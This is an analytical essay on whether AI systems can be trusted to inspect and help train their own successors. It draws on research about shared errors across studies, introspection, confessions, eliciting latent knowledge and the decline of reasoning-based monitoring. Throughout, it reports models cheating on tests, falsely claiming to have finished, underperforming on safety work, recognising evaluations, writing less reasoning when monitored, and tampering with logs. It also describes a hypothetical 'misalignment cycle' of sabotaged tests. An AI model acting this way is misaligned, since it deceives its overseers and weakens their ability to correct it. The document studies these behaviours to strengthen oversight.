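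Current models show a less subtle version of the problem. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. People can catch this fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible, but it is much harder to catch when nobody knows whether the AI's assigned inspection could have succeeded.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being flawed before ten studies begin. In each study, a sound model always gets a reassuring result, and a flawed one gets it half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, in which case even a flawed model would get ten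 reassuring results. The chance of a flaw is then about 1.1%, roughly a hundred times higher, although the results are the same.

Copies of one model are particularly likely to share an assumption, and they can produce a thousand studies as easily as ten. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate doesn't solve this either, since existing versions lack a good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on each other. Choosing only the most important studies would make the findings easier to combine, but if the AI chooses them, people are trusting its judgement again.

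Other sciences have made worse mistakes and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the decisive experiment would be to give a powerful AI an opportunity to cause a disaster and see what it does, which nobody can do safely. They are right about disasters, but models at work in a company have thousands of chances to do minor harm, and their overseers learn from those. How much the overseers learn about the rare, serious cases depends on whether a model acts from the same motives in those cases as in the minor ones.

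Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares the inheritance of such errors to the telephone game. Over several generations, "check your work carefully" could become "make your work look carefully checked".

### When the inspector wants something

The situation is worse if one generation does have bad aims. As in the secret loyalties scenario, an AI that does much of a company's research could pass its bad aims on by tampering with its successor's training, and could sabotage the tests that should reveal this. The company would then use the successor to help develop the generation after that, and each flawed generation would be more capable than the last. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

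Parts of this are already technically possible. AI agents generate some of the data and scenarios that companies use to test new models, and they filter and summarise the findings. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an OpenAI incident report called "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", and note that OpenAI's agents have launched work with monitoring switched off. Nobody has observed a whole cycle.

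An AI running such a cycle would risk creating a more powerful rival if it could not verify what its successor would aim for. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a stronger successor threatens the goal-directed AI that builds it for the same reasons that a stronger AI threatens people.

Copying the goal doesn't solve this. If an AI's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible itself, a successor with the same goal will want to make them itself too, and the two will compete for steel. Giving both the goal of maximizing paper clips, whichever AI makes them, wouldn't be reliable either, because training can produce a goal that only resembles the one it rewards. Salib cites a program that learned to open locked chests in a game where keys were scarce. In a version with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.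 Similarly, an AI rewarded for paper clips might come to value bending metal while its successor came to value casting it, and each would regard the other as a failure.

Salib then asks in what order AI will gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and controlling the result. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks the most likely is that AI recognises the risk first, then learns to improve itself, and learns to control the result last. Recognising the risk is the easiest because the other two abilities require it. A capable AI would therefore stop and work on control before improving itself further, and progress would level off near human ability, at least if the choice were left to the AI.

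AI progress has not levelled off so far, even though models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, which is about systems with lasting goals of their own. It is unclear whether today's models have such goals.

If Salib is right, the misalignment cycle is harder to sustain than it sounds, because a builder that can't control its successor's aims can't reliably pass on its own bad ones. But sabotaging the overseers' tests is much easier than controlling the successor's aims, so the successor might end up with aims that neither its builder nor its overseers wanted.

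The argument also affects how to interpret an AI inspector's approval. An AI with its own reasons to worry about its successor would inspect it with great care, but it would check whether the successor shares the inspector's aims rather than people's. These checks are equivalent if the inspector's aims are sound. Otherwise, careful inspection makes matters worse by helping to pass unsound aims on to the successor.

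### An outside check

The first AI system in the chain is therefore especially important. Outside evaluators recently examined one company's case that its current models are safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the company's models. Such misalignment would mean seriously bad aims that affect a model nearly everywhere and that nobody has noticed. The report supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier Anthropic models, deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained these particular models, and tests and audits of them. Each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the arguments must be fairly independent for their combination to justify "very unlikely".

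The tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones may share a weakness. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, the tests of current models are less reliable, and so is any experience with earlier models that also came from tests. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a sensible extra check if it is given little weight, but relying on it heavily would be a small example of the circularity that worries critics.

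Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, published in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

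When each model inspects its successor, the reason a model was judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. If it was judged safe because it is weak, that doesn't show it is honest, which an inspector has to be. Weakness will also stop being a reason to judge models safe, because each generation is more capable than the one before.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR had much better access for a second assessment, on AI that does AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early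 warning threshold. In an accompanying study, METR estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it redacted parts of this study to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it can't judge which one METR should have preferred.

### The case for using AI inspectors anyway

People who favour automated alignment research acknowledge most of these dangers. They mainly argue that AI will speed up other AI research regardless, and human inspectors will fall behind. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer, "If progress speeds up, you don't have better options." The obvious alternative is to slow progress down, but Transformer reports that no company seems willing to do this alone.

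A second argument is that people don't have to solve the whole problem themselves. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think people are ready to align an AI far more intelligent than themselves. Leike instead wants to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that people would trust more than themselves to do it. This seems "much easier" to Leike, and the model could then work on the harder problem. Leike has also conceded that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models aren't really superhuman.

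Joe Carlsmith, who now works on the document that describes how Claude should behave, gives the most detailed defence in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith takes the difficulty of checking the work seriously, but suggests starting with the parts that are easiest to check. Experiments are easier to judge than philosophical arguments about future AI, and scientists in other fields have long practice in judging them. Automated experiments could improve interpretability and show how training in one situation affects behaviour in another, which would help people judge the harder work later. Overseers can also examine how an AI produced its research, so they don't depend entirely on recognising a good answer.

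This is a good reply to Bowkis and colleagues, who list a better understanding of such generalisation as one of two ways forward. It doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to decide what the experiments imply, and it assumes there will be time to do things in the right order. Another objection, which Transformer quotes Carlsmith making, is that the plan is circular. An AI capable enough to be really useful for safety might also be capable enough to be dangerous, so people would need a good deal of alignment before they could use it. This is less of a problem for a model that only inspects, since it can work without internet access and without permission to change anything.

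The defenders can also cite *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which tested AI researchers on ten known problems in models and compared them with 28 human researchers, each of whom had published on the relevant problem. The AI researchers could reduce the failures. But benchmarks or auditing tools could already measure all ten, and according to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study also did not test whether the improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks, which a successor would go through.

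Somebody has to decide when an AI is ready to inspect its successor, but the alignment researchers whom the publication Transformer asked knew of no test for that. Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to build one. An AI could hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a team of people and AI systems could then try to find them. Non-experts could use AI to answer questions that only experts can judge, and experts could then mark the answers. Researchers could also give an AI the notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in its training data and check whether it reaches the right conclusion.

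Tests like these would measure competence and reveal some shared errors. They are weaker on honesty, because a dishonest model can behave well when it suspects a test. The best protection against this is probably to use inspectors from different lineages, such as an older model from before AI did much of the research, or a rival company's model. These inspectors would have less in common with the successor and less reason to protect it. They would also tend to be weaker or less familiar with its design, so overseers would gain independence but have to accept a wider gap in ability. Using a rival's model would also mean letting it examine a company's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies would be reluctant to do so.

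## How far to believe what the AI says about itself

Overseers who can't find an independent inspector can still ask the AI that built the successor, which may know things about the work that nobody else does. How far they should believe its answer depends on whether the AI knows the truth, whether it will say so, and whether anyone could tell if it didn't. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. For example, an honest AI will still report that all is well if it has passed on a trait it doesn't know it has.

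Here, a chess program "knows" that a move loses if its internal activity contains that information and the information guides its play, whether or not the program can report it.

### Whether the AI knows

An AI can answer some questions about itself, such as which files it changed last week, from records that overseers can also check. It can't learn what its weights are by thinking about them, any more than people can count their own neurons that way. The harder questions fall between these two kinds and concern what is happening inside the network at the moment and how the model tends to behave.

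Simply asking a model about its internal activity is a poor test. Models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so a model can write a convincing description even if it is inaccurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) addressed this problem by altering the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models in a known way and checking whether they reported the change.

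Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word, such as "bread", recorded its activity just before it replied, and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder is a pattern that stands for bread. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activity, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

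When Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to Claude Opus 4.1's network, the model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and location, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never claimed to detect anything. It also reported the thought before writing anything that could have given the concept away, so it can't have found the answer by reading its own words. Adding the same patterns did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions.

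A yes from this model is therefore much stronger evidence than a no. If experimenters inject a thought in half of all trials, a yes makes it nearly certain that they injected one this time, but a no lowers the chance only from 50% to 44%. This is a problem for overseers, because they will usually get the answer "nothing unusual". The experimenters also helped the model by telling it what to look for. When Lindsey just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected thought.

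In another experiment, Lindsey made the model say an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and made up a reason for saying it. So the model does check its earlier intentions, which is a real form of introspection. But someone who alters the record of those intentions can cause the model to report them falsely, even though it isn't lying.

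Later work has found the ability fairly robust. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues saw moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many different prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant character that developers train into it late in the process, which suggests that this later training brings the ability out. Developers can also teach the ability directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a small model with 7 billion weights learned to name injected concepts, including one that was not in its training data.

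A model that notices a foreign thought might still not notice an aim that has been in its weights from the start, since it has no normal state without that aim for comparison. Models' reports about their lasting tendencies look even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models, asked how they would behave, and compared the answers with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.22 when the models only had to say which of two situations would affect them more. But it was still 0.16 when they were asked about AI assistants in general instead of themselves, so most of their accuracy probably came from general knowledge about AI rather than self-knowledge. The models also understated their harmful behaviour.

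### Whether it will admit it

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Each model presumably had the record of its own work in front of it, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the failure to admit cheating. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

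The best-known attempt to train models to admit misbehaviour is OpenAI's work on confessions from December 2025, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises. Joglekar and colleagues trained a model to write a separate confession after its main answer, and rewarded the confession only for honesty, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That average includes cases in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess. If it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those.

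A grader also has to decide whether a confession was honest before rewarding it. This is easy if the model skipped a test and the log shows it. If the grader can't tell, training rewards confessions that look honest, whether or not they are.

Researchers hope that honesty learned on easy cases will carry over to hard ones. *Split Personality Training* cites an encouraging result in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit hidden aims. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagree about whether such training carries over from the laboratory to real use.

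*Split Personality Training* keeps the honest persona in a small add-on to the weights, which is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the add-on therefore can't change how the model works or make it worse at its job. Overseers of a self-modifying AI might also like this approach because they could train an add-on for each successor themselves, without the previous generation's help.

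Models also confess to things that aren't true. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often models confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into them. Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 17.5 to 20% of answers to relevant questions, and two versions of Qwen in 0 to 2.5%. One of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so some of these confessions may be true. But false confessions quickly make true ones less useful. Suppose one model in ten has a trait, and those models admit it 80% of the time. If the others falsely confess 20% of the time, a model that confesses has only a 31% chance of having the trait. If they falsely confess 2.5% of the time, the chance is 78%.

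A made-up confession can also be specific. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained student models on the output of teachers with planted quirks, then asked the students about themselves. Their confession rate varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control student trained on a harmless teacher's output also confessed. The goals it claimed were mostly to keep users engaged and collect data, and the details depended largely on the question. An overseer who asks a leading question could therefore get a detailed confession from a sound model and reject the model because of it.

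### Two reporters who give the same answers

Training for honesty works best where people can check the answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why it might fail elsewhere. They describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. The footage looks fine to people watching it, although the AI's internal activity may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

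Developers could try to get at that information by training a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the AI's activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. An honest reporter, which puts what the AI knows into words, would do well in this training. But so would a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer, because the two reporters agree whenever people are right.

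An honest reporter and a people-pleasing one give different answers in cases like the photograph, and developers can't train on those cases unless they know about them. They can stage a few thefts and supply the right answers. But the people-pleasing reporter can match those answers by imagining a person who knows every trick the developers thought of staging.

Checking the reporter's answers is not informative by the standard for an informative inspection. An honest reporter and a people-pleasing one are equally likely to get a million checkable questions right, so the right answers don't change the odds between them. Human mistakes also make the training favour the people-pleasing reporter. If people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the people-pleasing reporter agrees with all 10,000 labels and the honest one with 9,980.

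Repeated redesign makes the problem harder. Each generation knows more that people don't, so the cases people can label cover less of what the reporter will have to answer. An honest reporter also has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones, which gets harder as those concepts move away from people's. A reporter that predicts what a person would believe is about as easy to learn for the fiftieth generation as for the first, because people stay the same. Since training tends to find whatever is easiest to learn, a method that produced an honest reporter for early generations could later produce one that predicts people's beliefs instead, and its scores would look just as good.

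Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so they went through many candidates and tried to describe a situation in which each would produce the wrong reporter. Their failure to find such a method doesn't show that ordinary training goes wrong in ordinary cases, and the honest reporter may often be easier to learn. But overseers would need evidence for that other than the reporter's good record.

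### Notes the model writes for itself

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which provides another kind of testimony besides interviews. This text is more like a person's working notes than interview answers. On a hard enough problem, the model needs the notes because it can do only so much computation between one word and the next, so it can't easily leave out a step it depends on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, calls this written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warns that the opportunity may be fragile.

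*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must hold before such notes count as evidence, one of which is that the reader catches the harm in them. If each condition independently held 90% of the time, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

AISI has published two studies of how this is changing. For the May 2026 report, which Taylor (2026) describes in *Loss of Oversight*, AISI staff interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Models' written reasoning was the most informative signal, but its usefulness was at risk. Watching only a model's actions gave a minimum level of oversight, which works when the harm is obvious. Models were increasingly recognising tests. Future systems might also store their memories as numbers instead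 of text, or keep changing their weights while in use.

Taylor's informal verdict on present oversight was "Not great, not terrible". The report's ratings of how likely and how serious each problem is apply only to the period before AI research is fully automated, so they are a guide to the first few generations of a self-modifying AI and may be optimistic for later ones. AISI also pointed out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

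By December, AISI had tracked some of these properties through its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The clearest change is in how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

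Another group got a similar answer with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model did so well that the tasks were barely hard enough to measure it. The same group had earlier forecast about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 by the end of the decade.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, although they still find it hard. OpenAI titled a March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In AISI's December tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only what models do when instructed, so it has no figures for how often they do this unprompted.

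Some models also seem to take their readers into account. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Overseers should trust notes that a model writes with a reader in mind about as much as they trust its answers in an interview.

Much of this comes from ordinary progress, not from anyone's wish to hide. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that the better a model predicts text after its first round of training, the more it can do without written reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence for this link. Some architectural changes have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra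 reportedly passes its activity through the same layers more than once, which would let it do more computation per word.

Wang, Low and colleagues also found that training with rewards, and training on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over its visible reasoning. An AI that builds its own successors is likely to use a lot of both, so each generation's visible reasoning could become a little less dependable than the last, even if nobody intends it. The researchers call their two measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

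OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning, according to The Stack. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that such monitoring "has no good substitute now".

The reasoning an AI writes as it works still has some value. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, and they described this openly in the reasoning they wrote at the time. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, especially when a harmful act is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Even if an AI can do forty minutes' worth of competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning, it may need to write it out to plan the sabotage of a research programme, which would take most people longer.

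Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows it. This is measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, there is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning lets someone predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carried about 0.53 bits.

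The method needs no monitor and no labels, so it doesn't train the model to get past the people who will inspect it. Bakker, Anwar and colleagues tried it on three models whose reasoning they had made less informative in different ways, and all three improved. But the method rewards reasoning that predicts the next answer, so an aim that affects nothing until much later might not show up in the reasoning.

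### When the AI argues for its successor

If overseers can't read any of this well and have only the AI's argument for its successor, Conitzer expects them to accept it. In October 2026 he took part in a working group, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One proposal was to have the AI do all the work while people approve each step. Conitzer worries that people would stop understanding the steps but keep approving them because the AI argues that the steps are safe. He gives the example of judges who defer to a program's "high-risk" label in bail cases.

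Conitzer asks whether a judge would ever overrule the program but doesn't cite a study. Kentucky began requiring its judges to consult a risk score in 2011, and the economist Megan Stevenson (2018) found that they often overruled it. But a bail judge has decided thousands of similar cases and can weigh their own view against a score that comes without reasons. An overseer of an AI's fiftieth generation has seen at most forty-nine others and may not have understood the last ten. The AI would also give reasons chosen to suit the listener, and AI advisers with a covert assignment have already proved persuasive.

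A flawed AI could argue as well as a sound one, so a persuasive case from the AI is no evidence that its successor is safe. Overseers can guard against being persuaded by deciding, before they hear the case, which results would make them refuse the successor. The working group's spreadsheet of conditions is a start on such a list, though Conitzer found many of the conditions unsatisfying. If the AI then explains why a condition on the list no longer matters, the overseers have a good reason to stop.

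Conitzer also objects to handing the judgement over entirely. If people leave all later alignment work to an AI, choosing that AI is the last alignment work they do, and they have to get it right.

### Testimony that doesn't need trust

Courts learn even from witnesses who have every reason to lie. An answer is informative if the witness would be less likely to give it if it were false. Overseers can make this true of an AI's answers about itself in several ways.

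Overseers can measure how accurately the AI reports on itself by asking about things they already know, without the AI knowing that they do. Lindsey's experiment is one such test. Another is to plant a flaw in a successor and ask the AI that built it what is wrong. The result applies only to the generation tested and the kind of question asked. A good score on injected words would be weak evidence of how accurately the AI reports hidden aims. Taylor notes that flaws a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch, so overseers should expect to do worst on those.

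Asking for answers that somebody can check also helps. "The fault is on line 4,012" is useful even from an untrustworthy AI, because overseers can look at the line. They can also check predictions, even if nobody knows the answers when asking. Overseers could have the builder predict what its successor will do in 10,000 situations, then pick 500 at random and run them. As with reading a sample of code, this would expose a builder that lies often but would probably miss a single lie. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that a current model would do badly at predicting even its own behaviour, in which case overseers would learn not to rely on it. The test is limited to situations that people can stage, which excludes a real chance to seize control of the company's computers.

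Several models can be questioned separately, as police question witnesses, because truthful witnesses agree without having to confer. Suppose instead that two models each invent false answers to ten questions, and each question has four equally plausible false answers. If they choose independently, the chance that they agree on all ten is one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Independent answers are hard to get from AI models. Two copies of one model will tend to tell the same lie without conferring, because they are the same network. And if overseers ask only whether the successor has a fault, every model that knows of one and lies about it will say no. So overseers should ask for details and question models from different lineages, just as they should choose AI inspectors from different lineages.

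Overseers can put the same questions to the same model in a thousand separate sessions, and it will remember none of the others. Without memory or notes, a lying model has to invent the same story each time to stay consistent. If its answers differ, the model may be lying or may simply not know, and in either case its answers aren't reliable enough to justify approving a successor.

Finally, overseers can compare a model's statements with its internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They then fitted probes, simple formulas that read an answer from the internal activity. This activity still contained the right answer while the models were writing the wrong one. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the accuracy that the models lost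 when Bob was present, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it.

The probe carried over from easier questions to harder ones, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the vault problem. But the models were small by today's standards, and they lied according to a simple rule that researchers had built in. Taylor reports that some companies have begun to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced ways of reading internal activity are not mature enough to make up for the oversight being lost elsewhere. People also have to refit the probe for each newly trained successor, using questions whose answers they know.

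The probe can fail in the same way as the reporter, by picking up what people would believe instead of what the model knows. Overseers can test for this with questions that most people get wrong and a few experts get right. If the probe's answers match the experts', it is probably reading the model's knowledge. The test only covers mistakes that somebody has already discovered, and a much more capable successor will know about others.
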